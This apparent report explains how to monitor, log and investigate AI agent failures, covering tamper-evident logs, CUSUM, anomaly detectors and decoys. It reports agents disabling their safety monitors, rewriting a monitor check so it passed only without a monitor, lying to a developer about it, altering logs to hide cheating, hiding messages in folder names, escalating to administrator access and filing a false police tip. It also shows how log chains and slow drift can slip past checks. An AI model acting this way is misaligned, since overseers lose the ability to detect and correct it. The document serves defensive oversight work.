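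Even when the inspector knew the number format of the declared work, the researchers could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in that format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. The 116% limit is deliberately pessimistic, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% if the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose other strict conditions.

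Heat readings are unlikely to reveal much more about the work than power readings do, because the heat comes from the same electricity and reaches a sensor later and more blurred. They could still be a useful check on the power meter, because the heat the cooling system removes should roughly match the electricity entering the building. Someone who falsified one reading would have to falsify the other as well to hide the mismatch.

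The volume of network traffic can reveal large transfers. Copying a 500-gigabyte AI model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly seven minutes at full speed, which a company could notice if the connection is normally quiet. Sending a 5-kilobyte web form, about the size of a false tip to the police, takes 4 millionths of a second, so it is much harder to notice this way.

### Too small to see, or the same size as normal

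A single agent's power use would be too small to notice in the total for a large site. Suppose an agent's computing draws 1 kilowatt (kW). One rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system draws 190 to 230 kW, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), so the agent accounts for about half a percent of one rack's power and 0.001% of the power at a 100-megawatt site.

Kimpson and colleagues assumed a random meter error of about 0.5% in their simulations of facility power. On a 100 MW site, this would be 500 kW, or 500 times the agent's 1 kW draw. Averaging a million readings would reduce the error to 0.5 kW, but at 20 readings a second this would take about 14 hours. Over that time, the site's actual power use would rise and fall by far more than 1 kW as customers came and went.

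Even a more precise meter would not detect forbidden transactions, because they use no more power than permitted ones. At 1 kW each, the 1,206 agents in the Hugging Face incident would have used about 1.2% of a 100 MW site's power, but OpenAI had started them itself, so their power use would not have surprised anyone.

Power measurements can, however, show whether a log correctly records when a machine was busy. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, an A100 with no work to do drew between about 63 and 96 watts, with the upper figure occurring just after heavy work. A fully busy one draws about 370 watts. If the log lists a chip as idle all night and an independent meter on its cable shows 370 watts, either the meter is faulty or someone was using the chip. This check would detect a copied model or a hidden training run on the company's own chips, even if the intruder had deleted every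 log entry. It wouldn't reveal what the work was, or catch an agent that sends its requests to a model in another company's data centre.

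## What to record, and how to keep the record trustworthy

A power meter can show that a chip was busy all night, but investigators need a record of the agent's actions to find out what it did with the chip. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for that record. *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an ExecutiveGov article on a workshop run by the US standards agency NIST, notes that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

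### Listing every place where agents run

Investigators can only search records they know about. Anthropic's first review missed the January break-in because it left out some runs that nobody realised had internet access. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, around 3,400 times as many, and included the logs of subagents, which are agents started by another agent to do part of its job.

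An inventory should include every place where agents run, even if nobody expects them to do harm there. That covers products, scheduled jobs, training runs, evaluations, contractor-run environments, and anything the agents launch themselves. For each place, the owner needs to know which model runs there, which systems it may use, where its records go and how long they are kept. Saul (2026), who leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, also recommends cataloguing "non-human identities", such as the keys and service accounts that programs use to log in and the tokens that let one program act for another.

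Inventories quickly go out of date. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. In eight of them, someone had skipped an installation or registration step, or a diagnostic tool had failed in a way that looked normal. This is one small system, and Wu both ran it and classified its failures. Wu's remedies include software that makes the running jobs match the official list. A larger company can also compare its inventory with lists it keeps for other reasons, such as its bills for using AI models. An account on the bill but not in the inventory probably belongs to an agent that nobody is recording.

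### What one entry should contain

Suppose the agent from the earlier example has opened the payroll system with an administrator's password. The middle column of this table is an invented log entry for that action.

| Field | Log entry | What it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 Nov 2026, 02:14:07.310 UTC | What happened first? |
| Agent and run | address-tidier-07, run 5521 | What else did this run do? |
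| Parent agent | crm-coordinator-02, run 5498 | Which agent handed over the job? |
| Model version | model-x, build 2026-10-30 | Which other agents might do the same? |
| Source of instruction | Parent's message 14 | Did a person, an agent or a web page prompt this? |
| Tool call | Read table "payroll.addresses" | What did the agent try to do? |
| Result | Success, 340 rows | Did it work, and what did the agent receive? |
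| Credential | payroll-admin-03 | Whose access did it use, and what should we revoke? |
| Network destination | payroll-db, port 5432 | Did it go somewhere it shouldn't? |

Where an agent's instructions came from can determine whether its action officially counts as an incident. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. If an attacker hid an instruction in a web page the agent read, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. Investigators therefore need to be able to find out what the agent had read before they can apply the definition.

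The agencies also recommend keeping rejected actions and tool calls when investigators need them. If an agent guesses a password on its sixth attempt, a log of successful actions shows only one ordinary-looking login and omits the five failed attempts, which are much more revealing.

The software that carries out the action should write the entry, because the agent might misdescribe what it did. Ideally the payroll system would also keep its own log. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's report about itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as independent evidence. It also complains that the agencies' list of layers to monitor omits identity, meaning the accounts and tokens an agent acts through. A security company has an interest in finding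 such gaps, but the payroll example supports the complaint, because the clearest sign of trouble there is whose password the agent used.

### When many runs share a credential

Agents in OpenAI's research environment could install software packages from a store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, many research workloads shared the same Artifactory credential by design. Sharing is convenient, and it hardly matters which agent is using the credential if agents only download packages. But the agents also used it to leave each other notes, which grew into a message board. In June, agents exploited a flaw that turned this ordinary access into administrator access.

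When several runs share a credential, a service's log doesn't show which run sent a request. Suppose 600 runs share one credential and each sends a request every 10 seconds, so the service receives 60 requests a second. An investigator could try to match a suspicious request to a transcript by its time. If the service's clock and the transcript's clock might differ by half a second in either direction, about 60 requests would fit. The request's content or network address might narrow this down, but a separate credential for each run would identify the run immediately.

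Sharing a credential also makes it harder to stop a misbehaving agent. Revoking the credential would cut off all 600 runs, and the person on duty might reasonably hesitate to do that over one odd request.

OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution", and it removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. But on 9 July agents obtained year-long tokens for anonymous access. An anonymous token is at least as bad for attribution as a shared password. The Mitiga co-founder recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential that grants only the access the agent needs and that the company can revoke separately.

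### Linking entries from different systems

One job can leave entries in a dozen logs, and investigators need a way to link them. The usual standard for web services is Trace Context, from the World Wide Web Consortium. Each request carries a 32-character identifier for the whole job and a 16-character identifier for the step that sent it. If the coordinator, the address agent and the payroll system all record both identifiers, a program can reconstruct which step led to which.

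The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common field names for AI systems, including the agent, the model and the tool. Another open standard, SPIFFE, gives each running program a short-lived identity that other programs can verify. Companies can use these for agents now, but official guidance for agents is less advanced. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may update its log-management guidance to cover AI, and that separate work could establish common practices for tracing what AI systems do.

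A trace can connect the work of different agents only if they communicate through channels that carry its identifiers. In July, OpenAI's agents sent messages by putting the text in the names of folders they created in Artifactory. Even if every request had carried a trace identifier, an agent that read a folder name would not have received the sender's identifier with it. The two agents' jobs would have appeared unrelated in the trace, and an investigator would have needed the folder names to connect them.

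### How much to store, and for how long

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each completes ten 300-step runs a day, for a total of 3 million steps. A short entry like the one above might take 1 kilobyte, and the full contents of a step, including the model's reasoning and the tool's output, might average 20 kilobytes. The company would produce 3 gigabytes of short entries and 60 gigabytes of full contents a day.

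The last column of the table shows how many of the five 2026 incidents compared earlier would still have had a record of the first harmful act when someone recognised the failure, based on each incident's detection lag.

| Records kept for | Short entries | Full contents | First act still on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.09 TB | 1.8 TB | 1 of 5 |
| 90 days | 0.27 TB | 5.4 TB | 3 or 4 of 5 |
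| 183 days | 0.55 TB | 11 TB | 4 of 5 |
| 365 days | 1.1 TB | 22 TB | 5 of 5 |

The incident missing at 183 days is the January break-in. Even a year may be too short for failures that nobody has found yet.

Storing the data is fairly cheap. At an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a year's worth of full contents would cost about $440 a month. A platform that makes everything instantly searchable costs far more. If it charged $2 for each gigabyte it took in, the contents alone would cost about $44,000 a year.

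The US government recently revised its logging rules, partly because of cost. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the White House budget office, OMB, dropped its 2021 requirements after criticising "the retention of vast quantities of logging data". The replacement, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), tells agencies to prioritise logs that help them monitor networks in real time and investigate after a compromise.

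These purposes need different storage, because a live monitor mostly needs recent data quickly, while an investigator can often wait a few hours for old data. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* gives the federal baseline as six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable ones. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a tier for evidence that nobody may alter. It also warns against keeping the only copy in the search platform, which may discard details as it takes in data. AI-written summaries of transcripts can save reading time, but they shouldn't replace the originals either.

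Careless logging can use far more storage than a long retention period. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far, so a logger that saves every request in full stores the early steps repeatedly. In a 300-step run, this multiplies the stored content by about 150, which would turn the company's 22 terabytes a year into about 3.3 petabytes. The logger can avoid this by saving only what is new at each step.

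Victims may need to keep logs longer than the agent's operator does. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after it arrived, and could still find it in their records. If they had kept records for only 30 days, they would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened.

### Legal minimums and privacy

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide these systems (Article 19) and the organisations that use them (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical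 devices.

The Act would probably not have helped with the break-ins described earlier. It generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model's release, and many ordinary coding agents aren't high-risk systems under its definition. Even where it applies, six months would almost certainly have been too short for the January incident.

EU data protection law, however, requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data protection law requires something different. Agent transcripts make this conflict worse because they can contain anything the agent read. If an agent copies strangers' data from a database, the transcript may hold a second copy. The National Law Review advises companies to work out before an incident how they will preserve evidence while meeting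 their retention schedules and privacy duties.

One compromise is to keep the short entries for a year or more and delete the full contents sooner, unless an investigation needs them. But deleting the contents can lose important evidence. In the Philadelphia case, a short entry could have shown that the agent submitted a form on a police website, but only the contents would have shown that the form was a false witness statement. Passwords are easier to handle because the logger can replace each one with a label before saving. The record then shows which credential the agent used without exposing the password to everyone who can read the log, including other agents.

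### A chain of fingerprints

An agent with administrator access might be able to edit its own log. OpenAI found that models involved in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received.

A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different result. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

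hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of rows, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 1.

| Entry | Action | Rows | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read customer addresses | 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 019 |
| 2 | Read payroll addresses | 340 | 7 × 19 + 340 = 473 | 473 |
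| 3 | Update customer addresses | 12 | 7 × 473 + 12 = 3,323 | 323 |

Now suppose the agent wants to hide what it read from payroll, and changes 340 to 0.

1. Anyone who recalculates entry 2 gets 133, but the log still has 473, so the edit is obvious.
2. The agent replaces 473 with 133. Entry 3 should now be 943, but the log has 323.
3. The agent replaces 323 with 943. The log is consistent again, and nobody can detect the edit from the log alone.

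For this reason, the logging software has to send a copy of each entry and its fingerprint to a system that the agent can't write to. That copy still ends in 323, which exposes the edit and preserves the original entry. The software should send each copy immediately, because if it sent them once an hour, the agent could rewrite up to an hour of its history without leaving a mismatch. The outside system should also use different credentials, or an agent that steals an administrator's password may be able to alter both copies.

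The toy rule would miss a change from 340 rows to 1,340, because the fingerprint would still be 473. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain can't reveal that an event was left out of the log. If the logger had not recorded the payroll access, the update would have come straight after entry 1, with the fingerprint 7 × 19 + 12 = 145. The chain would be valid and the outside copy would match. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the logger wrote it. Detecting either problem requires a separate source, such as the payroll system's own count of the rows it sent out.

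Deleting personal data from a chained log would break the chain, so the company can put only a fingerprint of each step's contents in the chain and store the contents elsewhere. It can then delete the contents without changing the chain. Someone could still guess a short text, such as a phone number, and test whether its fingerprint matches. To prevent this, the company can add a random value to the contents before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the contents.

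### Agents that switched off their monitors

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened the monitoring of AI misbehaviour. A hash chain would probably not have revealed either case, since neither involved editing old entries.

In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn feedback from the workplace chat app Slack into test tasks, and told it not to post any messages there. The agent at first decided that this rule didn't cover safety alerts, and its subagent warned against silencing them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). But 82 messages after the researcher's instruction, while repairing the system that produced the tasks, the agent applied the rule to alerts too, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Agent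 OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. On its orders, the subagent emptied the lists of alert recipients and made it impossible to save a result unless alerts were off.

The monitor kept recording its findings, so a later search could still have found any misbehaviour. But nobody would have known to search, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In the second case, three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent had to copy part of another program into a developer's code. That program had no monitor. Another agent had told Astra never to disable monitoring, but when Astra passed the job to a subagent, it loosened this to monitoring "as appropriate" to the program they were copying. Both Astra and the subagent took that as permission to remove the monitor from the developer's code. They also replaced the test that checked for a monitor with one that passed only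 if there was none. When the developer asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

Replacing the test was like altering two power meters so that their readings agree. Anyone who ran the tests afterwards would have seen them pass. A company that relies on such a test to protect its monitoring has to keep it where the agent can't edit it.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. The agent was still monitored, but the new software wasn't. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI monitors its Codex coding agents from the service that handles requests to the model, which the agents can't reach. Monitoring is easier to leave out in evaluations, because OpenAI doesn't require it for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna. Such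 exemptions may be reasonable individually, but they also leave unmonitored code for agents to copy.

OpenAI doesn't know why its agents disabled their safety monitoring. They may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may have a "propensity to evade misalignment monitoring", a phrase that *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, in Engadget, quotes from the company. To find out, OpenAI plans to re-run the agents from the same points and examine the models' internal activity. The answer would help predict what agents will do next, but a monitor they can't switch off is useful either way.

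OpenAI has specifically instructed Auto-Review, a tool that checks agents' actions, to block attempts to disable monitoring. The tool was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so this alone isn't very reassuring. OpenAI also plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to automatically shut down anything that falls short. Checking that every running program is sending records to the monitor is simpler and can help with this. If the system that starts programs counts 412 running and the monitor receives records from only 409, three are unmonitored, whatever their tests show.

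Companies also need to test that their checks work. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months, and now deliberately breaks parts of the system to see whether the alarms go off. NIST and the other agencies recommend having a shutdown policy for monitor outages or tampering, and confirming that logging works before restarting any agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

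## Detecting failures as they happen

A live monitor reads records as they arrive, so it can raise an alarm or stop the work while a failure is still happening. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them. The simplest monitors cost far less, but they only work if someone knows in advance what the failure will look like.

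### Fixed rules

A fixed rule describes something that should never happen, such as an agent contacting a machine that isn't on its list. A program checks the rule at every step, which takes almost no computing time. Alarms are easy to understand because each one comes with the rule the agent broke.

Rules can catch a silent failure if they check the right thing. Pandey and Singh, who found the gateway that lost conversation turns, describe another gateway fault that affected tool calls. A model can request several tool calls at once, and the gateway passes them on in fragments, each numbered to show which call it belongs to. The faulty gateway mixed up these numbers, so the receiving program joined separate calls into one unreadable instruction. Because the request still returned the standard success code, a rule that checked error codes would have missed the fault, but a rule that every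 tool call must be complete and readable would have caught it immediately.

Rules cover only what their author thought of. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions for Claude Haiku 4.5 did not mention submitting forms, and the model sent the police a false tip through a form. A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks anything the author forgot, but it also blocks harmless actions, so people loosen it.

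This has happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users can write rules that let certain commands run without their approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

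After its July incidents, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and to give the monitor the same information. The capture-the-flag exercises had lacked such a list. Someone still has to write the list for each exercise and keep it up to date, which is the main drawback of fixed rules.

### Reconciliation against an independent record

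Reconciliation means checking that two records of the same events, kept by different systems, agree. The designer needs to know only which records should match, not how a failure will happen. In 1986, the astronomer Clifford Stoll investigated a 75-cent difference between two records of computer use at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. The difference led him to an intruder who was using the laboratory's computers to break into military ones, as he described in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989).

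Live reconciliation has to allow for delays. Suppose a company's agents make ten payments a second and the bank's record of each payment arrives three seconds later. A monitor that compared running totals would always find about 30 payments missing. It could instead match each payment to the bank's record by reference number, and raise an alarm if no match arrives within ten seconds. Matching payments individually also catches errors that cancel out in the totals, such as one payment that is £50 too high and another that is £50 too low.

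If data pass through a long chain of agents, the monitor should compare the last record with the original source, not just the record before it. If each comparison between consecutive records allows a 1% difference, ten in a row could all pass while the final figure is more than 10% wrong. Liu reports that in a company's experiments, recorded data matched the actual state 87.4% of the time at two steps and only 23.5% of the time at ten, although no step reported an error. Liu also promotes a remedy in the paper, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

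Reconciliation misses harmful acts that both records describe correctly. In the payroll example, the agent's transcript and the payroll system's log would show the same login. The method also takes more work than a fixed rule, because someone has to obtain the second record, often from another organisation, and investigate mismatches that turn out to come from late or badly formatted entries.

### Statistical change detection

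If there is no second record, a monitor can still check whether a number has changed. The obvious way is to set a limit and raise an alarm whenever a single hour exceeds it. This works well for a sudden jump but badly for a small, lasting rise, because no single hour looks remarkable. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from many hours:

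S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − k)

Here x(t) is the count in hour t, the mean is the normal count, and S starts at zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k every hour stops ordinary variation from building up. S can't go below zero, because otherwise a few quiet weeks could cancel out a later rise. In the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that k should be half the size of the rise one wants to detect.

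Suppose an agent normally makes 20 outbound requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 5, and its owner wants to detect a rise to 25. The owner sets k at 2.5 and h at 25, so each hour adds the number of requests minus 22.5 to the running total. The rise begins in hour 4.

| Hour | Requests | Requests − 22.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 18 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | −1.5 | 0 |
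| 4 | 26 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 22 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 31 | +8.5 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 24 | +1.5 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 19 | −3.5 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 28 | +5.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 27 | +4.5 | 19.5 |
| 11 | 22 | −0.5 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 29 | +6.5 | 25.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the ninth hour of the rise, although even the busiest hour was only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Investigators can also use the table to choose a starting point, which here is hour 4, because the usual estimate of when a change began is the hour after S was last zero.

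After a rise to 25, S grows by 2.5 an hour on average, so it should take about ten hours to reach the threshold, which is also 25. Published tables give more precise figures, using standard deviations as the unit. In that unit, k is 0.5, h is 5 and the rise is 1. For these values, a table from the statistical software company SAS gives an average delay of 10.38 hours and an average of 930.89 hours, or about 39 days, between false alarms.

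An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas gives, provides a check. If b = h + 1.166, which is 6.166 here, then:

time between false alarms ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²) = (e^6.166 − 7.166) / 0.5 ≈ 938 hours

Replacing k with k − 1, or −0.5, gives a delay of 10.3 hours after the rise. Another table in the same slides lists an h of 5.071 for an average of 1,000 hours between false alarms, which is consistent with about 930 hours for an h of 5.

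An hourly limit would have to be set at about 35 requests to produce false alarms as rarely as CUSUM, and it would take about 52 hours on average to detect the rise to 25. But it would usually detect a jump to 45 within the first hour, slightly sooner than CUSUM, so people often run both.

The size of the rise affects how much gets out before the alarm. The delays below come from the SAS table, and the last column is each delay multiplied by the hourly increase.

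| New hourly average | Average hours to the alarm | Extra requests by then |
|---|---|---|
| 21.25 | 142 | 177 |
| 22.5 | 38 | 95 |
| 25 | 10.4 | 52 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 45 | 1.7 | 42 |

An agent that sends data out slowly can therefore send more of it before anyone notices. Lowering h would shorten the delays but cause more false alarms. Raising h from 25 to 30 would increase the time between false alarms to 2,553 hours, but detecting the rise to 25 would take 12.4 hours instead of 10.4. This would probably be a good trade for a company with a separate counter for each of 1,000 agents, because it would reduce false alarms from about 26 a day to about 9.

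The published figures assume that each hour's count is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of real traffic because busy hours tend to follow one another. In Bourazas's example, a chart designed for 200 observations between false alarms had only 38 when neighbouring observations had a correlation of 0.5. The standard remedy is to predict each hour's count from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. Low counts also need a slightly different rule. *CUSUM Design for Detection of Event-rate Increases for a Poisson Process* shows that the usual formula for k isn't always the best choice when events arrive at random, if one measures the delay from a chart that has already been running for some time.

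CUSUM needs very little computing, but a ten-hour delay makes it useless against anything as fast as Slammer. It also can't detect a failure that leaves the count unchanged. If the agent replaced its 20 legitimate requests with 20 harmful ones, S would stay near zero.

### Learned anomaly detection

In learned anomaly detection, a program learns from examples which combinations of many measurements are normal. The immune-inspired detectors of the 1990s did this with system calls. For agents, the examples are whole runs.

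Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested the approach on two multi-agent systems. One answers questions about the stock market, using three agents and nine tools. The other does research and writes, using nine agents and six tools. They ran 525 questions through the stock-market system with each combination of three versions of its instructions and three AI models. The paper gives the total as 4,275 runs, but 525 × 3 × 3 is 4,725, which matches the sum of its normal and failed runs. The writing system supplied another 894 runs.

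A run counted as a failure if it contained an error, if it used any agent or tool more than once, or if it departed from the path that an expert expected. The researchers reduced each run to 16 features. These described the path the run took, how long it lasted, how much text the models processed, the prompts, and which model was in use. They then compared several methods, including these three:

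| Method | What it learns from | Accuracy, stock market | Recall, stock market | Accuracy, writing | Recall, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and failed runs | 98% | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| SVDD | Normal runs only | 96% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| K-means | Runs without labels | 85% | 95% | 83% | 81% |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees. SVDD draws a boundary around the normal runs. K-means sorts runs into groups and treats small or sparse groups as failures. SVDD is probably the most practical, because normal runs are much easier to collect than labelled failures.

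The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because 62% of the stock-market runs were failures. In a service where 2% of runs fail, only about 37% of the same SVDD detector's alarms would be correct.

The failures in the test also closely resembled those in training. Pathak and colleagues used 70% of each system's runs for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the test, and never trained a detector on one system and tested it on the other. Each stock-market question had nine runs. The paper doesn't mention keeping a question's runs in the same set, so the detector was probably trained on other runs of many of the questions in its test.

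Many of the failures didn't need a learned detector. A run that used a tool twice was a failure by definition, so a fixed rule could catch every such run. The number of tool calls was also one of the most useful features. A fixed rule could catch every run with a recorded error too, though that isn't really a silent failure.

The harder failures to detect were short runs that took the wrong path without repeating anything or producing an error. In the stock-market test, XGBoost missed 13 of 438 failures, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues traced the misses to these short runs, which look almost normal, but they don't report how many such runs the detectors caught. Based on their totals, the test contained between 29 and 216 such runs. If all 13 misses were of this kind, XGBoost missed between 6% and 45% of these runs, for which a learned detector would have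 been most useful.

Newer tests have used failures that the detector's developer hadn't seen. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier based on a language model examines the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. According to Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

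This is better evidence than a test on runs from the training system, but Apollo wrote both sets of attacks, so the two sets may have a lot in common. Anthropic also says the 7% shouldn't be taken as the miss rate for real work, because the attacks were deliberately malicious and designed to find the classifier's weak points.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Anomaly detection based on machine learning was popular with researchers in 2010, but few organisations used it to protect real networks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has already seen. A spam filter, for example, trains on huge numbers of wanted and unwanted e-mails. An anomaly detector usually trains only on normal activity and has to treat everything unfamiliar as suspicious. This would work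 if the training data included every harmless thing that could happen, but new harmless things happen all the time on a real network, such as when a company wins a large customer or an engineer copies a database to test a backup.

Mistakes also do more harm in security. A bad recommendation does an online shop almost no harm, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. If an alarm shows only that something was unusual, the analyst also has to work out what it means. Sommer and Paxson called this the "semantic gap".

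Analysts who see many doubtful alarms may start to dismiss real ones. In a similar case at Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Harmful behavior can also be common. Anthropic's models were supposed to scan networks and guess passwords in their capture-the-flag exercises. A detector trained on earlier exercises would have learned that these techniques were normal, so it might not have flagged a run that was harmful because it used them against a real company.

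Sommer and Paxson advised developers using machine learning for security to target a narrow kind of attack and to understand what a detector can and can't find. Lecture slides from a Stanford course restate their advice, including a preference for classifying known kinds of activity over looking for outliers. The slides suggest using machine learning to find which features matter, then building a simpler detector from those. The results from Pathak and colleagues would suit this approach, because someone who learned that the number of tool calls was so informative could set a limit on it.

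A newer approach uses language models to judge an action against a written description of harm and give a reason that an analyst can check. This narrows the semantic gap, but somebody must again describe the harm in advance. The reason could also be wrong, so an alarm with an explanation isn't necessarily more accurate than one without.

### Slow drift that becomes normal

A detector's profile of normal activity goes out of date, so most operators update it. But frequent updates can hide a slow failure. Suppose an agent starts at 20 requests an hour, and its requests grow by 1% a week because it is copying slightly more data each week than it should. After a year, it makes about 34 requests an hour. If the monitor recalculates the mean every week, the hourly average is never more than about a third of a request above the previous week's, and CUSUM won't detect the growth. If the mean stays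 at 20, the hourly average passes 22.5 in the twelfth week, and CUSUM will almost certainly have raised an alarm by then. But it would also raise an alarm if requests had grown at the same rate because the company gained customers.

One solution is to keep an old profile as well as the current one. The current profile catches sudden changes. Every month, someone compares it with the profile from a year earlier and has to explain the difference. An attacker who knew this could still move slowly, but would have to stay within a limit that no longer rises every week.

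An agent can drift from its operating rules without being attacked. Liu reports that agents at one company followed the rules 94% of the time in their first ten sessions, but only 61% of the time by sessions 180 to 200. The average drop was less than a fifth of a percentage point per session, which is too small to detect by comparing one session with the next.

A profile can also contain failures from the start. In AISI's tests, about one run in five went beyond what the exercise allowed, so a detector trained on those runs would have treated breaking the rules as fairly normal. Similarly, in the power-monitoring experiment, hidden training in the calibration data raised the alarm threshold.

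Checking against a written standard avoids both problems, because the standard doesn't change when behaviour does. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and messy code had built up in the system that ran them. A fraction of runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach them to hide what they are thinking. In April, the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month and required them to meet an agreed specification. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. The freeze had a serious drawback, since improvements to the environments had to wait while staff checked them.

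### Decoys

A decoy is a false credential, file or record that no legitimate process should touch. Its designer doesn't need to know what normal activity looks like or how an intruder works, because any use of the decoy is suspicious. Stoll filled an account with decoy documents about a military network, and the intruder spent long enough reading them for the authorities to trace the call.

In the payroll example, the company could put a fake administrator password next to the real one in the file that the agent found. The fake password wouldn't give access to anything, but any attempt to log in with it would raise an alarm. Just opening the file shouldn't raise the alarm, because backup programs and virus scanners open files all the time.

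The chance of catching the agent depends on how many real passwords there are. If the agent picks passwords at random and stops when one works, the chance that it tries a decoy is:

chance = decoys / (decoys + real passwords)

Two decoys among three real passwords would catch the agent 40% of the time. Reaching 80% would take 12 decoys. Keeping two decoys but removing two of the real passwords would raise the chance to 67%. These figures assume that the agent can't tell decoys from real passwords, but an intruder may be suspicious of a password that nobody has used for three years.

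Decoys can also reveal copying. A company could add a fake customer to its database, with an e-mail address that appears nowhere else. A message to that address means someone has copied or misused the record, though it may arrive months after the copying.

Decoys take little effort to create and cause few false alarms, but employees may find them by accident, and the company needs a secure list of which items are fake. Decoys detect only failures that involve exploring or taking something. They can't detect a wrong calculation, or an agent that goes straight to the right password because its instructions include it.

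### Stopping an action before it runs

An alarm can come too late if the harmful action takes only a second. This matters most for actions that are hard to undo, such as transferring money, deleting data or sending a message. Partnership on AI recommends stronger real-time controls for such actions, and for agents that have access to sensitive data or can freely choose their tools.

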